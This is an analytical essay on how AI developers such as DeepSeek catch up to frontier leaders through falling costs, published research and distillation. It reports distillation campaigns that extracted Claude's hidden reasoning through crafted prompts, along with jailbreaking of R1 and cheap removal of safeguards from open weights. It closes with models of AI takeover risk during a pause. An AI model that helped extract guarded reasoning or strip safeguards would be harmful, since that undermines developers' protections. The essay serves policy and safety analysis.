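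The cost attracted more attention than the scores. The figure circulating in January, about $6 million, was DeepSeek's estimate for V3. CTV News reported that the company gave no figure for R1 until September, when it put the cost at $294,000. That covers 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Of the total, $202,000 was for R1-Zero, $82,000 for R1 and $10,000 for preparing training data. The reinforcement learning ran on 512 chips for less than twelve days.

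Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that the $294,000 is in addition to the cost of the base model, for a total of about $6.3 million. That total leaves out most of what it took to develop the model, including salaries, pilot runs on a smaller model, and two approaches that Guo and colleagues tried and abandoned: scoring each step of the reasoning, and searching through possible answers as a chess program searches through moves. It also leaves out the chips, which DeepSeek or its parent company had to obtain before their use could be priced by the hour.

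Repeating the final runs would therefore have cost roughly $6.3 million, but that figure excludes the cost of working out what to run. Anyone who began after January 2025 could download V3, read which approaches had failed and pay only for the final runs. Avoiding that research cost is a large part of why following is cheaper than leading, and DeepSeek made the saving available to every developer in the world.

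### The reactions

Nvidia's shares fell by about 17% on Monday 27 January as the stock market reacted to the news. Nolan (2025) reported in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* that on the same day Altman called it "invigorating to have a new competitor" and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

Four days later Altman took questions on Reddit. According to Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*, he said OpenAI would produce better models than DeepSeek, "but we will maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years". The admission carries some weight because Altman had a commercial reason to play down the threat and knew what OpenAI had not yet released. VentureBeat reported that in the same session he said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness and was discussing whether to release model weights. He added that not all his colleagues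 agreed and that it was not the top priority. By April, industry insiders were telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI found a fully closed approach harder to justify as its advantage shrank.

Steven Adler, who had led safety work at OpenAI, announced on the day of the market fall that he had left the company. Nolan quotes him describing "a really bad equilibrium" in which, even if one laboratory wants to develop AGI responsibly, others can cut corners to catch up, pushing everyone to go faster. Adler wanted the companies to be candid about the regulation needed to stop this. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the contest a race towards the edge of a cliff.

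Adler had resigned late in 2024, before R1 came out, so R1 can't have changed his mind. But he was describing the weak point in the plan to use a lead for safety work, which is that a leader's good intentions do not stop its rivals from catching up. Altman's promise of earlier releases that same day was a small example of the pressure Adler meant, since releasing sooner usually leaves less time for testing.

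It is less clear whether DeepSeek had cut corners on safety. Guo and colleagues trained a safety scorer on 106,000 labelled examples and rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's. DeepSeek's own service adds a filter that reviews risky conversations, but the downloaded weights don't include it. Guo and colleagues also warn that people can trick R1 into giving dangerous instructions, that better reasoning makes those instructions more workable, and that further training can remove its safeguards. In an interview with Schneider soon after R1's release, Amodei discussed, among other subjects, how readily DeepSeek provided information about bioweapons.

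### A breakthrough or the trend?

Many people took R1 as proof that neither secrecy nor spending could still protect a lead. Amodei gave the most detailed reply about a week after the release, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that DeepSeek had done roughly what one would expect from falling costs, and that the only novelty was that a Chinese company had done it first. Amodei ran a competitor and was writing to defend limits on chip sales to China, so his figures are worth checking.

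He guessed that the cost of training a model to a given level was falling about fourfold a year. American companies had trained comparable models nearly a year before V3, so on trend V3 should have cost three to four times less. He also judged V3 to be worse than those models by the equivalent of about a factor of two in training cost, which brought the expected difference to about eightfold. Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that means $30 million, V3 should have cost a little under $4 million, so DeepSeek's $6 million was not unusually low.

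The conclusion depends heavily on the fourfold guess. Amodei's team published an estimate of 1.68-fold a year in 2020, though it counted only gains from better algorithms, and he thought the pace had increased since. At 1.68-fold, the same calculation predicts about $9 million, which puts DeepSeek ahead of the trend. With either figure, the gap is much smaller than the "$6 million against billions" that many people described that week.

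Amodei also disputed that DeepSeek was a small company, citing reports that it had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion. He guessed that the big American developers had two to three times as many. If costs fall fourfold a year, a developer with half the leader's compute reaches a given level about six months after the leader, and one with a third reaches it about nine and a half months after. Amodei put V3 seven to ten months behind the American models. The difference in chips is therefore enough to explain V3's lag, without assuming special ingenuity at DeepSeek or a failure of American secrecy.

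R1 followed o1 more closely than that, and he offered an explanation. Every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning for reasoning because it was so new, and an extra million dollars bought enormous gains. He called this a "crossover point", at which several companies could build good reasoning models if they had a strong base model. He expected it to pass quickly as the leaders raised their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and more. His essay does not discuss R1-Zero, which was arguably DeepSeek's most original result because it showed that a model could reach this level without human examples of reasoning.

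OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek denied. The supplement to the Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), acknowledges that V3's web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models but says DeepSeek did not add them on purpose. To test whether such text was necessary, Guo and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from August 2024, before o1 was public. Its AIME score reached 22.3%, against 7.9% for the ordinary version of the model. That is far below R1's score, but the gain can't have come from o1's reasoning. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper for Nature, told Scientific American that other laboratories' replications also suggested the method worked without OpenAI's examples.

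DeepSeek did copy OpenAI's goal. OpenAI could hide its algorithm and o1's chains of thought, but once it released o1 in September 2024, every developer knew that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked, and that it worked better with more compute. That knowledge is very useful to a research team deciding how to use scarce chips.

The plan to use a lead for safety work is in more trouble if R1 was on trend than if it was one team's breakthrough. A breakthrough might never be repeated, but steadily falling costs bring followers to every level the leader reaches, usually within a year. The leader stays in front only by spending more and moving on, so it starts to lose its lead if it pauses.

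### What later models settled

Since then, keeping methods secret has protected very little. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all the 2025 work on reinforcement learning for language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI's parent agency, NIST, noted "growing depth" in China, as more companies were building models at the country's frontier. Amodei had written that the period in which several companies could produce good reasoning models would soon end. Taken literally, that forecast was wrong, because the number of such companies grew.

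He was closer to being right if he meant models that match the best. DeepSeek took fifteen months to get from R1 to V4, and its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), put the new model about three to six months behind the frontier. CAISI estimated that V4 was eight months behind, twice R1's lag behind o1-preview. V4 Pro was also much bigger than V3, with 1.6 trillion parameters, so DeepSeek had not found a way to keep up without building bigger models.

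The detailed results suggest where spending still matters. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on all three sets of competition mathematics, the skill for which R1 became famous. But it scored 46% on a test of abstract reasoning where GPT-5.5 scored 79%, and 32% on hacking challenges where GPT-5.5 scored 71%. A program can check the answers to those tasks too, so R1's training method should in principle apply to them. Long tasks need far more compute per attempt than exam questions do, which is one likely reason for the gap and roughly fits Amodei's argument. Guo and colleagues had already explained that R1 improved little on V3 in software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate that they could not do much training.

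DeepSeek's clearest advantage since R1 has been price, though a smaller one than the talk of January 2025 implied. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. In September 2026, DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash with benchmark results above those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Franzen (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* that early outside evidence pointed to good performance for the price, not a clear lead in intelligence.

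Altman's forecast has been the most accurate so far, mainly because of Google and Anthropic. Both companies had caught up with OpenAI on Epoch AI's index by the end of February 2026, while DeepSeek was still months behind.

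## How do followers catch up so quickly?

Developers at the frontier spend most of their compute on experiments, and many experiments fail. If a leader tries ten approaches to a problem at $50 million each and one works, the discovery has cost $500 million. A follower that learns which approach worked can repeat it for $50 million, plus the cost of getting the details right.

Sometimes a follower only needs to know that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first one did. Its best example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. After DeepMind showed that the program worked, a small academic team set out to reproduce it from a rough outline of the design. Within seven months the team had a program that scored 80% on a standard measure of accuracy,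 against AlphaFold 2's 90%. The team had probably used about half the computing power. DeepMind didn't publish its full method until the day the academics published theirs.

Followers in language model development can also distill the leader's finished model, and this practice has become the most disputed part of the competition between American and Chinese developers.

### How distillation works

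A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In the original form of distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to match all of a "teacher" model's probabilities. If p<sub>i</sub> is the teacher's probability for token i and q<sub>i</sub> is the student's, training reduces −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log q<sub>i</sub>, which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Suppose the teacher gives 90% to one token, 8% to another and 2% to a third. The student learns all three numbers from one example. If it were trained only on the tokens the teacher produced, the third would appear in about one example in fifty.

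This form passes on the most information per example, but it requires the teacher's probabilities, and companies that sell access to a model usually provide few or none. Developers therefore use it mainly to make small, cheap versions of their own models. Meta trained some of its Llama 4 models alongside a much larger one that was still in training, a method an outsider could hardly copy.

Outsiders use a looser form of distillation, though strict users of the term object to calling it that. They send questions to the teacher model through a paid interface, save the answers, and train the student model on them as if people had written them. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), which draws on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a typical case. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected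 about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and made 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They could then reuse the examples without paying OpenAI again.

A student model learns more from a chain of thought than from an answer alone. The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, while the chain of thought behind it runs to thousands of tokens, including checks and false starts, and gives the student guidance at every step. DeepSeek trained its small distilled models on this kind of text, using about 4 billion tokens by Epoch AI's estimate. That is roughly 0.03 per cent of the text used to train DeepSeek's V3-Base.

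Those small models also show where distillation fails. Epoch AI calculates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score severalfold on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, and more than a hundredfold on MATH, a set of competition problems. But a student model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 10 points lower on MATH than one with 32 billion, and 28 points lower on GPQA Diamond. A small model can apparently learn a style of mathematical reasoning, but it has less room for scientific knowledge. OpenAI's "mini" models also often do worse on tasks that need a lot of recall, even though voters in blind comparisons preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time.

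In reinforcement learning, a strong model can also grade work that a program can't check, such as a business report. A follower can pay to use a leading model to score its own model's attempts or to write the tasks. The follower's model then learns from its own trial and error, so it isn't limited to imitating the leading model. The follower still has to supply the compute and software for the training, and it may have to limit its use of the grader, as DeepSeek did with R1's trained scorers. Nathan Lambert, whom Epoch AI cites, argues that a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to reason well across many kinds of task.

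Distillation transfers a teacher model's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports experiments in which distilling a frontier model made the student model better at dangerous biological or hacking tasks, even when the training text contained little about either subject. A follower can therefore acquire part of a leader's capability without any of the safety work the leader did before release.

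### The accusations

According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface as early as 2024. When DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI began raising the matter privately with officials soon afterwards, the Taipei Times (2026) reported.

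In a memo to a House committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI said DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work. In passages quoted by The News, OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters. Its earlier denial concerned R1, not these newer claims.

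Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China. Anthropic traced some accounts to named researchers at DeepSeek and matched details of others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

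Anthropic's second report, in September, covered seven Chinese developers. The table combines the two reports.

| Developer | Exchanges (February report) | Exchanges (September report) | What the developer was after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million (May to July) | reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) | agents, coding, computer use, reasoning |
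| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) | reasoning, grading |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | agentic coding, tool use |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | not named | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) | reasoning, grading, hacking |
| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) | coding sessions, grading |
| SenseTime | not named | no count | transcripts bought from resellers |

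The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor measure of intensity. DeepSeek averaged more than 860,000 exchanges a day, over three times as many as Moonshot. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million a day.

Anthropic also reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling them, showed them Claude's replies, and kept exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Anyone who tested Kimi through its online service at that time may have been testing Claude instead. Testers avoid this problem by downloading Kimi's weights.

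The US government took up the accusations in stages. On 22 April, a House committee advanced a bill that would list companies that extract American models and allow sanctions on them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The next day Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued a memo blaming "industrial-scale" campaigns on entities based mainly in China. The memo named no companies, according to Defense One (2026). On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. They were more careful about the state's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence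 advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. A spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. AsiaOne reports that in private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

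The US government has been slow to punish companies accused of distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions in July, according to *American AI Companies Have Accused Chinese Counterparts Of Stealing* (International Business Times, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had not put any company on its export blacklist over distillation. A bipartisan bill that month asked for federal guidance on how to resist distillation, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

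### How much did it help them?

Almost all the figures come from the US government or from American companies that compete with the accused. Anthropic has a further interest, because it used its February report to argue for limits on chip sales to China. But independent evidence supports the basic charge. Chinese researchers describe the practice in their own papers, and the Jamestown Foundation found that some of this work covers how to avoid detection. Outside analysts have also compared the words that different models overuse, and their results suggest that DeepSeek switched from using OpenAI's outputs to using those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give that evidence.

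None of this shows how much the followers gained. An official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

If each exchange contained about 10,000 tokens, as Lambert suggests, MiniMax collected some 130 billion tokens in the campaign Anthropic described in February. That is about thirty times what DeepSeek used to train its small models, and Lambert thought 100 billion could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of a model's training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to only 1.5 billion tokens, so the February report was weak evidence that DeepSeek depended on Claude. The roughly 120 billion tokens DeepSeek collected over two weeks in July are much stronger evidence.

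The September advisory also criticized DeepSeek's widely cited training cost of about $6 million because the figure excludes data obtained by distillation. Such data may not cost much, since even 100 billion tokens would cost only $1 million at an assumed $10 per million. The follower saves mainly by not paying for the research that produced the teacher model.

One large Chinese developer may have avoided distilling rivals' models. According to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, ByteDance's founder reportedly barred its researchers from the practice in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result. If so, the company at least believed that distillation would have sped up its progress.

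### Why the defences only partly work

OpenAI began hiding o1's reasoning in 2024, and Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning. This makes copied transcripts less useful, but followers can still copy the answers, and a model that can reason can usually be prompted to explain how it reached them. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. Another developer tried more than 12,000 requests to find wordings that would expose Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but it used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Anthropic has since made it harder for new accounts to edit the conversation that comes before Claude's reasoning, which is a common way to extract it.

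A market of resellers exists to replace banned accounts. These resellers open accounts with false identities and stolen cards, then mix a developer's requests with those of ordinary customers. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved to a second pool. SenseTime bought transcripts that intermediaries had saved from other people's conversations, so a ban on SenseTime's own accounts would not have stopped it.

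The American agencies also suggested that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objected that ordinary customers wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. This risk limits how aggressively a company can use the method.

Strict limits do seem to work better. Anthropic saw no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it offers only to selected customers. Z.ai tried to learn hacking skills from Claude Fable but gave up because of its safeguards. It turned to another American company's top model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. It judged both to have weaker safeguards than Fable. By December, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*, Chinese developers were rushing to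 Gemini because Anthropic and OpenAI had become harder to use. Because followers can choose which model to distill, the leaders' protection depends on the least guarded of their comparable models.

Z.ai's next model illustrates how little one company can achieve by holding back. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, reports that an American developer found in September that the model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Z.ai published the weights, and the committees estimate that removing the safeguards costs a few thousand dollars of compute.

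A developer that withholds a model also gives up sales that would help pay for its next one, and doesn't learn about the faults and uses that millions of customers would discover. If a rival releases something similar, the customers go to the rival. But keeping its best model back for safety testing also prevents outsiders from learning from the model in the meantime. How much this helps depends on whether its American rivals hold theirs back too.

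### Can copying make up for a lack of compute?

In an April 2026 essay, Epoch AI asks whether a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can compete. The ratio is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI considers three ways to close such a gap and asks whether each helps the poorer developer much more than the richer one.

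Better ideas don't explain why followers catch up so quickly. Scarce compute does push developers to be frugal, and DeepSeek has produced notable algorithms. But testing ideas at scale also takes compute, and richer companies can pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Reasoning models, the largest recent gain in efficiency, came from OpenAI.

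Copying the leader's ideas helps more, but Epoch AI doubts that it can offset a tenfold difference. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which would be unnecessary if imitation were easy. Even a follower that understood a new method perfectly on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime.

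Distillation is the best explanation for how followers catch up so quickly. Besides the small R1 models, Epoch AI points to Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in training tokens. Epoch AI offers what it calls a weak guess that distillation makes up for having several times less compute, but not ten times less.

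As a rough calculation, if costs fall fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute should be about 20 months behind. If distillation makes its compute go four times as far, it gains twelve months and is only eight behind, which matches CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If distillation makes its compute go only twice as far, it is 14 months behind. The match with CAISI's estimate proves little, since the rate of cost decline and the gain from distillation are both guesses, but a shortage of compute and a several-fold gain from distillation can together account for the gap that evaluators measured.

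Epoch AI wrote before Kimi K3 and the summer's campaigns. It based its estimate of what a follower could collect on MiniMax's exchanges, and Alibaba's later total was more than eleven times as large. More text does not bring a proportional gain, but the estimate may now be somewhat low. Epoch AI also thought the compute gap could widen in the near term, which would make catching up harder.

### Papers, people and theft

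Published research narrows the gap less than one might expect, because the leaders can read it too. DeepSeek's training algorithm for R1 was as available to OpenAI as to Moonshot. Published research helps followers catch up most when the idea comes from the leader, and the leading American companies now publish few of their best methods.

An open-weight release gives away much more, because other developers can build on the model and skip the cost of training a base model. They can also train their own models on its full output probabilities, without going through an interface that anyone could monitor. So when one follower gets close to the frontier and publishes its weights, the developers behind it get closer too. After DeepSeek released R1, several Chinese companies released open models, and Baidu cited DeepSeek when it dropped its commitment to closed ones.

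Staff who move between companies bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which approaches failed and how to keep a large training run stable. This probably matters most among the American companies, whose researchers live near one another, talk and often change employers. According to hearsay reported by Epoch AI, Anthropic reproduced a reasoning model within about two weeks of o1's announcement, which would fit the small gaps between these companies. Researchers also move to the leading companies, though, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay in the United States.

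Theft could erase a lead faster than anything else. A thief with a model's weights has the whole model, including abilities that distillation would lose, though not the knowledge of how to build the next one. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, described five levels of security for weights. Level three should stop criminal gangs and many insiders, level four should stop most operations by capable states, and level five should stop those states' highest-priority operations. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to prevent theft by criminals, corporate spies and ordinary employees, but did not promise to stop sophisticated insiders or a state that specifically targeted it.

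Limits on how much data can leave a company's network help protect a large model's weights, because they fill a terabyte or more, but don't protect methods, which may fit on a page or in someone's memory. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The distillation reports of 2026, by contrast, are about outputs that the accused companies obtained from commercially available models.

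### A follower that learns from the leader

Followers catch up quickly partly because the leader's releases help them. Each release shows followers what is possible, gives them a better model to learn from and to grade their own models' outputs, and saves them from repeating experiments that failed. A leader that pushes ahead to gain time for safety work therefore also speeds up the companies behind it, and gains less time than it would if their speed didn't depend on its own progress, as simple calculations of the lead assume.

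This dependence also gives some hope, because a follower that borrows much of its progress has less to borrow if the leader stops. Kratsios expects followers that rely on distillation to struggle as defences improve. But only part of a follower's progress is borrowed. Alibaba used Claude to produce text for its student models to copy, to help build its training systems, and to study new model designs. It would keep whatever it had learned if Claude were no longer available.

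## How much safety can a few months of lead buy?

A follower that copies much of its progress from the leader should slow down when the leader stops, so a six-month lead may allow a pause of more than six months. In *How to pace the US frontier*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated America's lead over China at about four to eight months. But they thought Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted.

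### How long a lead lasts once the leader stops

Lifland and colleagues explained the difference by saying that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that American researchers discovered. mtslive's *America First* similarly argues that open models from outside the United States borrow from American ones.

Their estimate of the lead is close to others. Epoch AI measured an average of seven months, and in November, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang put it at six to nine months. The one-year figure is much less certain because it is a judgment about something that has never happened.

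As a simple illustration, suppose the leader stops and the follower, with nothing left to copy, moves at a fraction q of its usual speed. A lead of L months then lasts L/q months. If q is one half, a six-month lead lasts twelve months. For the follower to take a year to catch up, q must be one third if the lead is four months and two thirds if it is eight.

A comparison of computing power gives a rough check on q. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, so he thinks the American developer's research is perhaps 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable models. If the Chinese developer now keeps pace by copying, then without copying it would move at a little over half its usual speed, and a six-month lead would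 last about eleven months.

The value of q may be higher. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay from inside the AI company Zyphra, argues that developers mostly use distilled data to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, and that the reinforcement learning produces the large gains. China also has plenty of experts who could write such data by hand, and its developers distill mainly because that is cheaper and easier. On this view, losing access to American models would raise their costs more than it would slow them down. With q at 0.8, a six-month lead would last only seven and a half months.

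If the leader halts but keeps selling access to its existing models, a follower six months behind can keep copying them through distillation until it draws level. The follower would probably lose little speed at first, then slow down as it ran out of things to copy. If it covered the first half of the gap at its usual speed and the second half at half speed, closing the six-month gap would take nine months. Lifland and colleagues' figure of a year therefore looks somewhat optimistic, unless the leader can also stop distillation.

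tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, recommend working on exactly that. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The derived part includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage and researchers who return home. A pause in American research would not switch off the smuggled chips or make the returning researchers forget what they know. Distillation deserves particular attention, they argue, because it probably contributes a lot and is relatively fixable.

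All of this concerns a national lead. OpenAI and Anthropic are only weeks apart, and each does most of its own research with plenty of compute, so q between them is probably close to one. If only the leading company stopped, the other would pass it in about the same number of weeks as the lead.

### From a lead to a spendable lead

If a leader wants to be R months ahead when it resumes work, it can pause for at most (L − R)/q months. The table shows this limit for R = 2.

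| Lead | Follower keeps its usual speed (q = 1) | Follower slows by a quarter (q = 0.75) | Follower slows by half (q = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 6 months | 4 | 5.3 | 8 |
| 8 months | 6 | 8 | 12 |

Lifland and colleagues' range for the lead implies that anywhere from two months to a year of it could be available for safety work. A government that wanted to be confident of staying ahead would have to plan for only two months. It could extend the pause if the rival turned out to be slow, but only if it could measure the rival's progress well, and measurements of released models disagree by several months.

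Theft could reduce every entry in the table to zero, which is why Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" without better security. Lifland and colleagues conclude that if companies race ahead with poor security, China may acquire superhuman systems right after they do, whereas companies that slowed down and improved their security might have a larger lead when such systems arrived. A leader with poor security should probably spend the early part of any pause fixing it, which leaves less time for alignment.

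### Gan's model

Extra months reduce danger only if safety researchers use them to develop effective protections. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modeled this in November 2026 in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The paper considers the takeoff, the period in which AI automates AI research and becomes far more capable than humans. The takeoff starts when AI can do all of a company's software engineering and ends when AI beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Lifland and colleagues' median estimates for its start range from 2027 to 2030.

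A developer in the model has compute that doubles every six months. At full speed, it uses 45% of its compute to serve customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research. Capability research speeds up as compute grows and as the developer's own AI models improve. Safety research builds up knowledge that protects against the dangers of every later AI model.

Gan measures danger as a hazard, the rate at which catastrophe arrives per month if it hasn't happened yet. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The hazard is

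λ = [h(F) + k(F) × (speed of progress)] × e<sup>−S</sup>

where F is the capability of the best model and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The term h(F) is the danger of having a model of that capability in operation for a month. The term k(F) is the danger of moving up to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. A pause removes the danger of moving up while it lasts, but the danger from the existing model continues. Adding about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves both.

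Gan set the model's numbers using a worked example from Lifland and colleagues. They supposed that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of AI takeover, and that careful regulation could reduce that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Gan treats the reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research still using its usual 5% of compute. To produce that reduction, each month of ordinary safety research must remove 8.3% of all later hazard.

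Gan's model assumes a value for a year of lead and calculates what follows for shorter pauses and for different uses of compute. It therefore can't be used to test whether a year of lead is worth having.

### What one, three or six months would buy

Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e<sup>−H</sup>. At full speed H is 1.39, which gives 75%. A pause of δ months at the start of the takeoff changes the total to

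H = 1.39e<sup>−mδ</sup> + w(1 − e<sup>−mδ</sup>)/m

where m is the safety knowledge gained per month of pause and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. The part containing w is tiny at the start, because the model in operation is not yet very dangerous. If safety research keeps its usual share of compute during the pause, m is 0.086. If it also receives all the compute that capability research was using, m is 0.186. A six-month pause of that kind reduces H to 0.46 and the probability of catastrophe to 37%.

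| Pause at the start of takeoff | Risk if safety research keeps 5% of compute | Risk if it also gets the capability research compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 1 month | 72% | 68% |
| 3 months | 66% | 55% |
| 6 months | 57% | 37% |
| 12 months | 40% | 15% |

The 12-month figures are Gan's, and the others follow from the same formula. After the pause, the developer goes through the same stages at the same speed as it would have without the pause.

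In this model, a developer that moves its capability research compute to safety during the pause gains slightly more safety in six months than it would in a year without the move. The move multiplies safety's share of compute by eleven but only slightly more than doubles the rate of learning. This is because safety research has diminishing returns to compute, and half of ordinary progress comes without any dedicated compute, for example from studying AI models already in use. A developer with a very short lead therefore can't make up for it by devoting much more compute to safety.

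The figures also assume that everyone at the frontier pauses. If three companies each account for a third of the hazard and only one pauses for six months, moving its research compute to safety, the overall risk falls to about 66%, not 37%, because the other two continue as before. The risk would fall further if the company that paused published what it learned and its rivals applied it. The last premise of the original plan, that developers use the safety work in the systems that matter, is therefore very important for a company that leads by a few weeks.

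People who think the danger is smaller should expect a pause to reduce it by fewer percentage points. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which gave a 25% chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. The six-month pause that would reduce a 75% risk at full speed to 37% would reduce a 10% risk to about 3.5%.

### A ceiling on risk and a deadline from the rival

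Gan mainly asks whether a government could promise both that the monthly hazard will never exceed a ceiling and that no stage of development will arrive so late that the rival gets there first. This is a harder question than how much a pause helps. He sets the ceiling at about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, or 4.9% in total. He allows a delay of 12 months, which is Lifland and colleagues' estimate of the catch-up time, not of the lead.

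Without any protection, the most capable model in the scenario would have a hazard of 2.82 a month, which means catastrophe would come after about eleven days on average. This hazard is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. If every chip were used for safety research, one halving would take 2.9 months, and reaching the ceiling would take at least 17.2 months.

The 18 months of normal development plus the 12-month delay give 30 months for the safety work. That is enough time unless safety research is much less productive than Gan assumed. Its productivity must be at least 17.2/(18 + L) times the assumed value, where L is the permitted delay in months. For a 12-month delay, the minimum is 0.57 times the assumed value. If safety research might be only half as productive as assumed, no allocation of compute can guarantee both promises.

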